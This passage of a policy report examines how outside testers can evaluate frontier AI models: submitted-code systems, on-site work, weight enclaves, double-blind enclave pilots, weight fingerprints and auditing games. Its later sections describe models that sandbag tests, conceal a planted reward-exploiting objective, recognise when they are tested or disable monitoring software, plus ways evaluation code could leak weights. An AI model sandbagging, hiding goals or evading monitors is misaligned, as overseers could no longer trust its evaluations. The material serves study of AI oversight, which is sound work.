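Shevlane also suggested that a researcher could upload a program that analyses a model's internals, and the developer could run it and send back the results. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) call the ability to run any process on a model without copying it "de facto white-box" access. In principle, such access allows nearly everything that holding the weights would, including altering activations.

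OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, has developed the best-documented version. It uses a free software library called PySyft and works as follows.

1. The owner gives the researcher mock data, which has the same structure as the real data but contains none of it.
2. The researcher writes a program and tests it on the mock data.
3. The researcher submits the program to the owner.
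4. The owner reads it and either approves it or asks for changes.
5. The approved program runs on the real data, on the owner's machines.
6. The owner can inspect the results before sending them to the researcher.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes an early use of these technologies at the video platform Dailymotion in 2023. Outside researchers wanted to know whether the platform's recommendation system favoured sexually suggestive videos. Their program ran on private records of its recommendations and found no disproportionate promotion of highly suggestive content. Because the researchers never saw the records, the two sides avoided an extensive legal review.

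OpenMined and the research group EleutherAI later tried the method on a language model's training data. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a search through more than 200,000 documents for mentions of three biological agents that stood in for more dangerous ones: the harmless soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and RSV, a common respiratory virus. The UK's AI institute supplied some of the documents so that there would be something to find.

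The program looked for keywords, giving more weight to words that were common in one document and rare in the rest. EleutherAI inspected the results and released only a summary.

| Search term | Share of flagged documents that were relevant | Share of relevant documents found |
|---|---|---|
| "subtilis" | 79% | 79% |
| "influenza" | 21% | 57% |
| "RSV" | 11% | 60% |

The demonstration worked as a test of the procedure, but the search performed poorly for two of the three agents. About nine in ten of the documents it flagged for RSV were irrelevant, and it missed four in ten of the relevant ones. The misses matter more than the false matches because, as OpenMined notes, a large model can learn a lot from a few loosely related documents.

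The evaluator could not read the missed documents to improve the search, as a researcher ordinarily would. The evaluator knew how many the search had missed only because EleutherAI already had a list of the relevant documents, which nobody would have for a real training set. OpenMined concluded that evaluators should measure how well a method works before they submit it, and that owners might release small samples to help improve it.

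Submitting code suits questions that the researcher can state in advance. Following up a surprising result is much slower, because each new idea needs a new program and a new approval. The evaluator also has to trust that the owner ran the approved program on the promised data. OpenMined acknowledges this weakness. Hardware that signs a record of what it ran could partly fix it.

### Supervised work on site

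Researchers with on-site access work at the developer's premises, on its machines. They bring questions and perhaps some tests, and leave with notes and conclusions that the developer has usually checked for secrets. This arrangement lets them explore, because someone who finds an odd answer can look at the chain of thought, ask an engineer about it and run another test the same afternoon.

On-site access also avoids some of the dangers of remote work. Tlaie and Farrell describe evaluators who fall for a fake login page, store a password carelessly or accidentally post an access key in public. These mistakes would matter less if evaluators could reach the model only from a particular room.

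Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". They thought that states would resist inspections by foreigners for fear of espionage, and wanted an international body similar to the one that inspects nuclear sites. That judgement is partly out of date, because METR has since worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic without a treaty. But those companies invited an American organisation whose staff they could vet. A European or Indian university would still face resistance over espionage.

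Working on site also limits how many people can test a model. A company can host six people, or perhaps sixty, but not the thousands who now test models from their own desks. After the visit, evaluators can't recheck a doubtful result unless the company invites them back.

### The Access–Risk Matrix

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as an open question how different kinds of access affect the risk of theft. Hurel and colleagues offer a first, rough answer. Their taskforce held three workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and people from frontier developers.

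Google funded the work. The taskforce considered access by evaluation companies and independent researchers but left out government regulators, so its report gives no guidance on how the European Commission should protect a model it had demanded.

The resulting Access–Risk Matrix has rows for kinds of access and columns for seven security risks. It splits the six kinds of access given in the report's summary into eight rows. An additional column, omitted here, covers using a model to cause harm, which Hurel and colleagues treat as an outcome of the other risks.

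| Access to | Model theft | Rebuilding its capabilities | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure | Stolen credentials | Access that outlasts the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Internals, reading | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Internals, changing | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
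| Settings | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| Computing hardware | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

"High" means an attack would be much harder without this kind of access. "Medium" means the access helps an attacker considerably, and "low" means it helps only indirectly. The ratings do not show how likely an attack is.

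Model theft gets a medium rating even when a researcher can only ask the model questions. An attacker could collect a very large number of answers and train another model to imitate them, which is called distillation. Hurel and colleagues suggest limiting queries, reviewing session logs and using a contract that forbids collecting answers for this purpose.

The rating rises to high when a researcher can read a model's internals, because someone who can read the weights may be able to copy them directly. The suggested safeguards include secure enclaves, working environments that block exports, and security screening for staff.

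Tools and connections are rated high in the last column because evaluators often connect a model to other software so that it can act as an agent. An attacker who has hidden a way in through that software may keep access after the evaluation ends. Passwords that expire automatically, a checklist for closing accounts and a contract with a fixed end date would help.

The rows are too broad to settle a real dispute. "Internals, reading" covers both a researcher who sees a few activations and one who can read every weight, although the risk of theft is very different. A developer could cite the high rating to refuse a modest request. Google, as a developer, also has an interest in how people see these risks. But Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and argue for safeguards that fit each evaluation instead of blanket restrictions.

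Their list of safeguards makes the developer responsible for every technical control, while responsibility for most of the procedures and all of the contract terms is shared. This is practical because the developer runs the machines, but it also means that the company being examined sets up the technical environment in which the examiner works.

### Weight enclaves in the SL5 draft

Stricter security would change what these arrangements could offer. Security Level 5 (SL5) is the top of RAND's scale for protecting model weights. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first draft of its requirements, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They belong to a non-profit taskforce that drew on security staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. The draft standard is voluntary and is meant to let developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

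The draft is designed to resist a state operation with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It puts the weights in "weight enclaves". A weight enclave is an isolated part of a developer's network inside a single building, unlike a secure enclave, which is a protected part of one computer.

The surrounding network has no connection to the outside world. Inside the weight enclave, computers run only software that the organisation has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Hardware also limits how fast data can leave, so that even an attacker who had defeated every other defence would take too long to get the weights out.

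Outsiders could still do research under these rules, but mostly by submitting code. The draft places fine-tuning and interpretability inside weight enclaves, so a researcher could hand over a finished program, wait for staff to test and sign it, and receive a short set of results. A university could not connect from its own campus. Researchers could visit, but those without the highest clearance would need a constant escort in any area with access to protected information.

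Researchers would have to do exploratory work on something less sensitive than the protected model. Outside the weight enclaves, the draft lets staff run unreviewed code in confined environments and use lower-risk models. A researcher could develop a method there and submit only the final version for the protected model, much as OpenMined's evaluators practise on mock data. Researchers working this way could easily miss faults that appear only in the strongest model.

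Two other provisions could obstruct safety testing. The draft requires developers to screen all incoming data for jailbreak attempts and to treat them as malicious code. Testers who study safeguards bring large collections of such prompts. Human reviewers can release quarantined data, so the tests could still go ahead, but each new batch of prompts might be delayed. Thiergart and colleagues also suggest removing a model's reasoning from its answers to reduce outgoing data. Testers would then lose access to the chain of thought unless they could analyse it inside the weight enclave.

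### Why the analysis has to move to the model

The limit on outgoing data works only if the weights are much larger than anything that legitimately needs to leave. This is true of written answers but not of a model's internal signals, as an example with made-up but plausible numbers shows.

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each one through a series of layers. Suppose the model has 100 layers, each layer produces 16,384 values per token, and each value takes up two bytes:

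100 × 16,384 × 2 bytes = 3,276,800 bytes, or about 3.3 MB per token

Recording all of a model's internal signals over a million tokens, roughly the length of several long novels, would produce about 3.3 TB of data. If the model has a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, its weights take up 1 TB, so the record of one modest experiment would be more than three times the size of the model.

Suppose the developer sets the limit so that copying the weights would take a year. That allows about 2.7 GB a day, or 32 kB a second, for all users together.

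| What leaves the weight enclave | Size | Time at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A million tokens of text, at four bytes each | 4 MB | About 2 minutes |
| One two-byte score for each of a million tokens | 2 MB | About 1 minute |
| Signals from one layer for a million tokens | 33 GB | 12 days |
| Signals from all 100 layers for a million tokens | 3.3 TB | More than 3 years |

A developer could put the signals on an encrypted drive instead, but the recipient would then hold a large record of the model's inner workings. Hurel and colleagues list activations among the data that could help someone rebuild a model's capabilities.

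Sending the analysis to the model is far easier. A researcher who wants to know whether the model recognises when it is being tested can train a probe, a small program that looks for a particular pattern in the activations. A simple probe for one layer needs 16,384 numbers, or about 33 kB. The probe can read the activations inside the weight enclave as the model produces them, and send out one score per token.

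### Who approves the code

Someone has to check that program before it runs, because code that can read a model's internals can also leak them. It could hide data in the last digits of a probe's scores, which might still look normal. The limit on outgoing data would make stealing 1 TB this way very slow, but a description of the model's design might fit in a few kilobytes. Thiergart and colleagues also warn that an attacker could combine individually harmless operations, so a reviewer has to consider the whole sequence.

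The developer's own engineers are best placed to spot a leak, but they work for the company that a finding might embarrass. Beers and Toner note that in every use of OpenMined's system so far, the owner could approve or refuse every question. A researcher can't easily tell whether the owner refused a question because the program was unsafe or because the question was unwelcome.

Beers and Toner suggest a law could require companies to cooperate with important research. They point to a US bill under which social media companies would have to give internal information to researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends that policymakers set up an independently mediated access programme. Shevlane imagines a central service that hosts many developers' models, with a body of experts deciding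 who can do what. That would take the decision away from the developers, but it would put many valuable models in one place for thieves to target.

A less drastic solution would be to divide the decision between the developer and an independent body. The developer could object only that a program might leak secrets, and would have to identify the lines of code responsible. The independent body would judge whether the research was worthwhile and hear appeals. Its reviewers would need enough access to tell a real risk from an excuse, so in a lockdown they would probably need security clearances.

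Having the developer approve a researcher's code also reveals the test, and the developer could then train its next model to pass. OpenMined is working on ways to keep the code private, but a developer that can't read the code can't check it for leaks, and the SL5 draft would not let unreviewed code run. A reviewer trusted by both sides could read the code for the developer without passing on the questions, though the developer would have to accept the reviewer's word that the code was safe.

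## How a secure enclave protects both the model and the test

A secure enclave can take the place of a human reviewer trusted by both sides. It is a hardware-protected part of a computer, designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read its contents. A developer can load a model into the enclave, and a tester can load questions. The enclave then runs the test and releases only what the two sides agreed to release.

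### Why testers have secrets too

Developers hide their weights to prevent theft. Testers have two reasons to hide their questions, according to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. Questions that reach the developer may end up in the training data for its next model, which would then score well without being any safer or more capable. Questions about weapons or hacking may also contain information that a government does not want to give a company.

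Test questions often leak into training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of the 31 models it examined. Many leaks are probably accidents, but a developer could also cheat. Volkswagen programmed some of its cars to recognise an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and to behave differently during it. An AI developer would not need to detect the test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and runs the model itself.

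Testers currently rely on developers' promises. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise not to store or analyse a tester's questions and answers without permission. Anthropic says its outside evaluators use a setting under which it keeps no data. Testers cannot verify these promises, so some withhold their best questions. The organisers of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set and never sent the fully private one to OpenAI's servers.

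Hiding the questions can also limit what an evaluator finds. After an early audit by the group that became METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known how they were working. An evaluator who wants that help has to give up some secrecy and perhaps some independence.

### What the hardware does

The chip's manufacturer, such as Intel or AMD, burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key, which it uses to sign statements, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signatures. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the public keys of its genuine chips. If the secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates, the whole system fails.

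When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in working memory. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk. An engineer at the cloud company who inspected the memory or the disk would find only scrambled data.

The computer also measures the enclave's software as it loads, calculating a hash of each layer from the firmware up to the application. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Changing a single character of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its hash.

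During attestation, the chip signs these hashes and sends them to the participants. Each participant first supplies a random number, which must appear in the signed statement so that nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one. The statement also includes a public key that the enclave has just created, which participants use to set up an encrypted connection that ends inside this enclave. They compare the hashes with the ones they expected and send their data only if every one matches.

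A hash alone shows that the enclave is running some fixed software, but not which software. Reproducible builds let anyone check which software it is. The software's makers publish the source code and set up the build process so that anyone who repeats it gets an identical file with the same hash. Most participants will never do this, but one honest person who rebuilds the software and publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

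The lowest layers of code inside the processor are closed, so participants have to trust the manufacturer with them. Trask and colleagues point out that these layers are the same for every customer, so a cloud company cannot alter them to target one victim.

Attestation does not guarantee that software is safe, because a program that copied every question to the developer would still produce a valid signature. The software therefore must not include remote logins or anything else that could let data out, and participants have to check this.

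Participants also have to trust the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer not to collude against them. Researchers have repeatedly published attacks on enclave hardware, and *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting on verifying AI, warns that enclaves typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks. It therefore matters who owns the building that houses the hardware, particularly if the owner is the developer whose model is being tested.

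### An evaluation from start to finish

OpenMined's PySyft software, which also runs the submitted-code system, coordinates an enclave evaluation.

1. The developer and the tester agree to work together. One of them starts an enclave, usually on a rented cloud machine, and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. Each side asks the enclave for its signed statement and checks the hashes.
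3. If their code has to fit together closely, each side can upload a mock version of its model or questions for the other to practise on.
4. Each side uploads its real material through an encrypted connection. The developer sends the weights and the code that runs the model, and the tester sends the questions and any scoring code.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. Nothing runs until both have approved it.
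6. The enclave runs the code and sends the results to one side or both, as they agreed when they submitted it.
7. The enclave shuts down, and its temporary memory key disappears.

Step 5 is difficult because the code can be secret too. A developer's code may reveal how its model works, and a tester's scoring method may reveal how to earn a good score. PySyft lets each side hide passages of its code. A companion tool then certifies that the hidden passages use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers, and that none of these operations can send data over a network.

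The list of operations allowed for the tester's hidden code also has to exclude any that could expose the model. Because the tester receives the results, a scoring program could otherwise be used to steal the model's weights by writing them into those results.

### The 2024 pilot

OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic first tried this in 2024, without using a secret model or test. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, in place of its own, and that UK AISI supplied five rows from a public set of biology questions.

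Writing, approving and running the evaluation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest working out what they were agreeing to. Participants said they wanted something like the padlock in a web browser, which indicates a secure connection without showing all the certificates behind it.

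The pilot also left a large part of the problem unsolved, because the researcher could see the model's full design. This did not matter for GPT-2, but it would for a commercial model.

### The 2026 pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test with real secrets (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). Its partners were OpenMined, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, the auditing organisation AVERI, and MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks. Trask and colleagues wrote the technical report.

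AVERI went first, using prompts from a reserve that MLCommons had never shown to any model. These prompts covered dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's institute then used its own private prompts, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the responses to its prompts.

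| | 2024 pilot | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, proprietary |
| Questions | Five rows of public biology data | Private prompts from MLCommons and Singapore's institute |
| Graphics chip | Nvidia H100 | One Nvidia H100 with 80 GB of memory |
| Processor protection | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
| Cloud | Microsoft Azure | Google Cloud |
| Who checked the attestation | Services run by Microsoft and Nvidia | Google's services were part of the process |
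| Code | Both sides could read and approve all of it | Some of Google's code stayed hidden |

The 2026 pilot showed that a leading developer and two outside testers were willing to trust an enclave with material they wanted to protect. This willingness was the main thing missing in 2024, and it required the agreement of Google's lawyers and security staff as well as its engineers. The participants report no attempt to break the enclave's protection, so the pilot did not show that it would survive an attack.

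Trask and colleagues admit several gaps. Google could not easily rewrite its software so that Gemini ran only on operations from open-source libraries, so some of the code stayed proprietary. AVERI could neither inspect that code nor confirm that it kept to the approved list. AVERI knew this and went ahead, but it had to trust that the code would not copy its prompts. The enclave was supposed to make that kind of trust unnecessary.

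Outsiders also could not fully reproduce the enclave's operating system. Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated the build process. But each build uses Google's private signing keys, so nobody else can produce an identical file. *Attestable builds* (2025) proposes building the software inside an enclave that certifies which source code went in and which file came out. Users would then rely on the hardware instead of on people rebuilding the software.

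Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. The design depends on the cloud company not colluding against its users, but here the cloud company was part of the same group as the developer AVERI was hiding its prompts from. Intel and Nvidia made the chips, so Google did not control everything. A more convincing trial would use another company's cloud, or at least let the tester verify the chip's signature without Google's help.

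### Size, cost and human effort

The model ran on one graphics chip. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is the small, cheap version of a generation Google released in 2025, though Google calls it "frontier class". A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 H100s just to hold its weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* judged in May that enclaves were typically not yet practical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

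Newer hardware may help. Google Cloud offers enclaves with Nvidia's Blackwell chips and is using them to run Apple's private AI service. But spreading a model over many chips creates a new risk, because the timing of the traffic between them could reveal something about the model's design.

The technical report says the enclave adds less than 5% to the computing required, but that figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia blog post, and the report gives no measurement from the pilot. An earlier prototype shows how heavily the cost depends on using graphics chips. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a small Llama model in an enclave that had only ordinary processors. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on similar processors without one, and $0.12 on a graphics chip. They expected a version with enclave-capable graphics chips to cost perhaps five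 times as much as ordinary computing, far more than Nvidia's figure suggests.

Trask and colleagues see the human work of negotiating contracts and reviewing code as the biggest obstacle now. A standard contract and a standard set of reviewed programs would reduce this work for repeated tests, but would help less when a tester wanted to try something new.

### What attestation leaves open

Attestation proves that a genuine chip loaded particular software, but does not by itself show which model the software ran. In the 2026 pilot, Google sent the weights into the enclave during startup, and the technical report describes no separate hash of them. Based on that description, AVERI had to rely on Google's statement that the weights belonged to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

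The public might not be using the model that was tested. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* warns that a developer could submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more helpful one. A developer could also update the model a week later without meaning to deceive anyone.

The signature does not verify the quality of the questions either. MLCommons cautions that a good score on its AILuminate benchmark does not mean a model is safe. The prompts are artificial, and scores vary with the choice of prompts. When the questions are secret, outsiders cannot judge whether they were too easy.

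A tester could partly fix this by publishing a hash of its questions before the test. Once it retired and released the questions, anyone could confirm that they were the ones it had used, and criticise them. AILuminate is already partly open. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language.

An enclave also does not ensure that anyone publishes the results. The technical report on the 2026 pilot contains no scores for Gemini. It does mention a developer that tested 27 private variants of a model on a public leaderboard and published only the best, which hiding the questions would not have prevented.

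The developer and the tester could use code that publishes the result automatically. In the system that Schnabl and colleagues propose, the enclave's signed result goes into a public log. If both sides approved this before the test, neither could hide a bad score. But a developer could refuse to approve it, and in a lockdown a government could forbid publication, as the White House did with CAISI's reports.

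### A fingerprint for the weights

A hash of the weights could show whether the tested model and the deployed model are the same. The enclave would calculate the hash after loading the weights and include it in the signed result. Changing even one weight would produce a different hash, and publishing the hash would not reveal the weights.

It is harder to prove that the public service uses weights with the same fingerprint. Schnabl and colleagues propose running the service in enclaves too. Each enclave would look up the audited fingerprint in the public log, compare it with that of the weights it had loaded, and stop if they differed. Every answer would come with a signed statement linking the question, the answer, the model and the audit result.

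Signing every answer separately would be slow, so *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a way to sign many at once. The enclave hashes each record, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair and repeats this until one hash remains, which it signs. To check a record against the signed hash, a user needs only one other hash from each round of pairing. For a batch of a million answers, that means about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. The user learns nothing about anyone else's conversation.

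Running a whole public service in enclaves would still be a major change for a developer, so other researchers have looked for ways to spot-check a service without them. Under *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of its model when it launches the service. It then keeps about 1 kB of records for each token it produces, and an auditor picks answers at random for the provider to prove genuine. Suppose the provider secretly uses another model for a fraction *f* of its answers, and the auditor checks *n* of them with a method that never misses a substitution. The chance of catching at least one is:

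1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If the provider substitutes 1% of its answers, an auditor who makes 300 checks has about a 95% chance of catching at least one substitution. If each check detects a substitution only half the time, the auditor needs about 600 checks for the same chance.

Such proofs have been slow to produce. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) estimate that a full cryptographic proof takes hundreds of seconds per question for a model with billions of parameters. Their faster method checks only a few randomly chosen parts of the computation. It can miss a single substitution, but repeated checks are likely to catch persistent cheating. Another option is to run the same question again and compare the answers. This is difficult because graphics chips may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly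 different results.

Developers also have reason to want this technology, since it would expose an employee or intruder who had swapped the model. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reported in October 2026 that the company had built a prototype, running on its live service, to check that outputs come from a particular set of weights. The company had also begun signing all its internal token traffic, which revealed one harmless glitch. For now this assures Anthropic about its own systems, but outsiders would need access to the evidence or a way to check it themselves.

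A fingerprint of the weights would also miss changes to the rest of the system. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, would have the same fingerprint if they differ only in their safeguards. Besides the weights, the certificate would therefore have to cover the filters, hidden instructions and tools. Developers change these often, and each change would need a new log entry and perhaps a new test.

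Another complication is that developers often compress models by storing weights with fewer digits to save memory, which changes the fingerprint. Schnabl and colleagues have the enclave do the compression and certify that the compressed file came from the original. The compressed copy may still behave differently. Their compressed Llama model scored 51.4% on a standard knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version, although part of the difference came from running it with different settings.

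A fingerprint would work best for a model that many people use, because any of them could check it. If a model were reserved for approved partners, only those partners could check its fingerprint. If a developer used a model only internally, nobody outside would have an answer to compare with the log.

### Can researchers explore inside an enclave?

An enclave suits a test that is ready to run, but exploratory research is harder, as it is with submitted code. If each new idea took as long to approve as the 2024 pilot, the two organisations would have to spend more than nine hours on calls together to approve 20 ideas.

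The two sides could instead approve a general tool once. A simple one would pass any question to the model and return the answer only to the tester. The tester could then follow up on surprising answers as freely as a paying customer can, without the developer watching. The 2026 pilot partly achieved this, because AVERI read the model's responses rather than receiving only a score. A system that released only a total, as Schnabl's does during an audit, would hide any strange answer that the scoring code was not written to detect.

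A tool for white-box work might let the researcher read one layer's activations, train a probe on them or alter them. The developer would have to approve these operations without knowing how the researcher would combine them, which would make the risk of a leak harder to judge than it is for a finished program.

Blind exploration also makes a developer's usual defences harder to apply. If the developer cannot read the questions, it cannot spot an attempt at distillation, though it could still limit the number of questions. Its staff also could not screen incoming prompts for jailbreaks, as the SL5 draft would require. A program inside the enclave could screen them and report only that it had blocked something, but the developer's reviewers could not read the blocked prompts to decide whether to release them.

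An enclave with no outside connection limits tests of AI agents. It would have kept Mythos 5 away from GitHub in July, but it would also have ruled out any test that needed the real internet. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would halt if a model altered its own test environment, because the hashes would stop matching. But they describe the hashing as happening when the software loads, so catching a later change would require hashing the software repeatedly.

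Researchers could explore a model on site and use enclaves for later testing. Once a visiting researcher had found a fault and written a test for it, other groups could run that test on later models without travelling or revealing their own versions of the questions. The developer would still have to approve the code each time, even for a test that had embarrassed it before.

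## How depth and time of access change what testers find

The access testers need depends on what they are looking for. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, distinguishes tests of dangerous capabilities from tests of propensities. Capability tests measure what a model can do, such as break into an unfamiliar computer system, while propensity tests measure what it tends to do, such as disable the software that monitors it or tell users what they want to hear.

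Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, so testers look for it mainly with propensity tests, which examine what a model tends to do. Their results are harder to interpret than those of capability tests. A single break-in to a well-defended network shows that a model is capable of it, but a model that behaves well a thousand times may have no unintended aims or may have detected that it was being tested.

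State testers run both kinds of test. Alongside its work on hacking and biology, UK AISI published alignment tests in November 2025 of three Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5.

### The case against black-box testing

Stephen Casper of MIT and his colleagues argued for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, restate the main point that an examiner who can only ask a model questions will never cover more than a tiny part of what people could type.

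This matters most for a backdoor, a fault that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the prompt. If the trigger is one sequence of five tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000^5 possible sequences, or about 3 × 10^23. A tester who tried a million every second would need about ten billion years to try them all.

A tester with white-box access can calculate which changes to a prompt push the model towards bad behaviour and apply them. This is much faster than guessing, though it may still miss what triggers that behaviour. The tester can also look for signs of deception in the model's activations. Casper and his colleagues also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" information, such as training data and the developer's own test results.

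Charnock and colleagues cite later studies in which attacks on a model's internals uncovered harmful behaviour that ordinary questions had missed. But these studies used models with public weights. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box testing on a closed model, so the best evidence for such testing came from models that a lockdown would not cover.

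### Searching for a planted flaw

Auditing games are a more direct test of whether access helps. One team trains a flaw into a model and other teams look for it, so the organisers know the right answer.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and his colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, gave a model the secret aim of getting high scores from the reward model, the program that rates its answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them and conceal what it was doing. It also exploited the other five, which suggested that it had learned the general aim rather than 47 separate habits.

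Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found the hidden aim by studying its internals, provoking it with unusual prompts and searching the data. The fourth team could only send the model questions and did not find the aim.

The result fits Casper's argument, but only one team had black-box access, and its members may have been less skilled or less lucky. That team also lacked the training data, so the experiment cannot show whether access to the weights or to the data made the difference. The data may have made the search unusually easy, because it contained documents describing the biases the model exploited. Training data would be unlikely to describe a flaw that arose by accident.

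UK AISI's game was harder for the searchers. It tested whether they could detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. AISI tried ten detection methods and published the results in December 2025. A red team prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities under certain conditions. A blue team then tried to identify the sandbagging models but could not do so reliably. Questions alone failed because the sandbagging models convincingly imitated weaker ones.

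Training the models worked better. Training on a single correct example of the test task was enough to bring out a sandbagging model's full ability. But the same training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so improvement did not prove that a model had been. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of December 2025*, training that discouraged refusals failed to bring out the hidden ability, as did training on tasks on which the models had not been underperforming.

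A state tester who can fine-tune a model may learn how dangerous it could be without finding out whether it was hiding something. Without fine-tuning access, the tester may not learn either of these things.

Planted flaws let researchers measure how often a method succeeds and how often it raises a false alarm, which they cannot do with natural flaws that nobody knows about. But the organisers can only plant flaws they have thought of. UK AISI's red team used password-locking, in which a model shows its ability only when the prompt contains a password. The December summary notes that this could make detection look easier than it would be for naturally arising sandbagging. It could also make detection look too hard, because a model that was really sandbagging might explain its strategy in its chain of thought.

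*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) is a UK AISI report on how oversight could deteriorate, and draws on interviews with 25 experts. In a personal comment on the report, Jordan Taylor wrote that auditors can usually find a planted goal if the model is aware of having it. They can do this by studying the model's internals, or by writing the first words of its answer and letting it continue. But Taylor suspects auditors are currently playing on "easy-mode", and expects the search to get harder as models get better at subversion and at understanding their own situation.

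### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues made the general argument for deeper access more specific by setting out three levels. They matched these to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the term in detail.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Black-box access with chains of thought, a version without safety training, and filters the tester can switch off | Also fine-tuning, next-word probabilities and the filters' responses | Also activations, gradients and fully customised fine-tuning |
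| Information | Hidden instructions, topics in the training data, details of safeguards | Also how the developer ran its own tests | Also the make-up of the training data and full internal test reports |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Models whose release depends on the result |

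They think developers could offer the second level today without much security risk. UK AISI and CAISI have already received parts of it, including scores from Anthropic's safety filters. The third level was still experimental when they wrote.

More of one kind of access does not make up for a lack of another. A tester with the complete training data could still miss a backdoor that would show up in the activations. Deeper access also takes longer to use. If a developer hands over hundreds of pages of internal results but allows only three days to read them, the tester can make little use of them.

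### A week instead of a month

Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week with each model. For Sonnet 4.5, UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week. By time alone, those tests would fall short of even Charnock's lowest level.

In a week, testers can run the tests they already have and try familiar attacks. Charnock and colleagues say that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually lack the time to design a new test, adapt an old one to the model or repeat a test that broke. So a short evaluation is likely to miss faults new to the model. It can also exaggerate a danger, because testers don't have time to check a surprising result.

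By the following summer, some testers said they were getting days of access where they had once had weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Researchers often had to share one connection to the model with other testers and soon reached its usage limit. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed these problems to the system being voluntary. Testers who depend on companies' permission have to "stay on their good side", which makes it awkward to demand another month.

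Good tests can also be expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a well-known hacking benchmark, based on unpublished flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would have been bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A national cyber agency may already know of such flaws, which would give a state tester an advantage.

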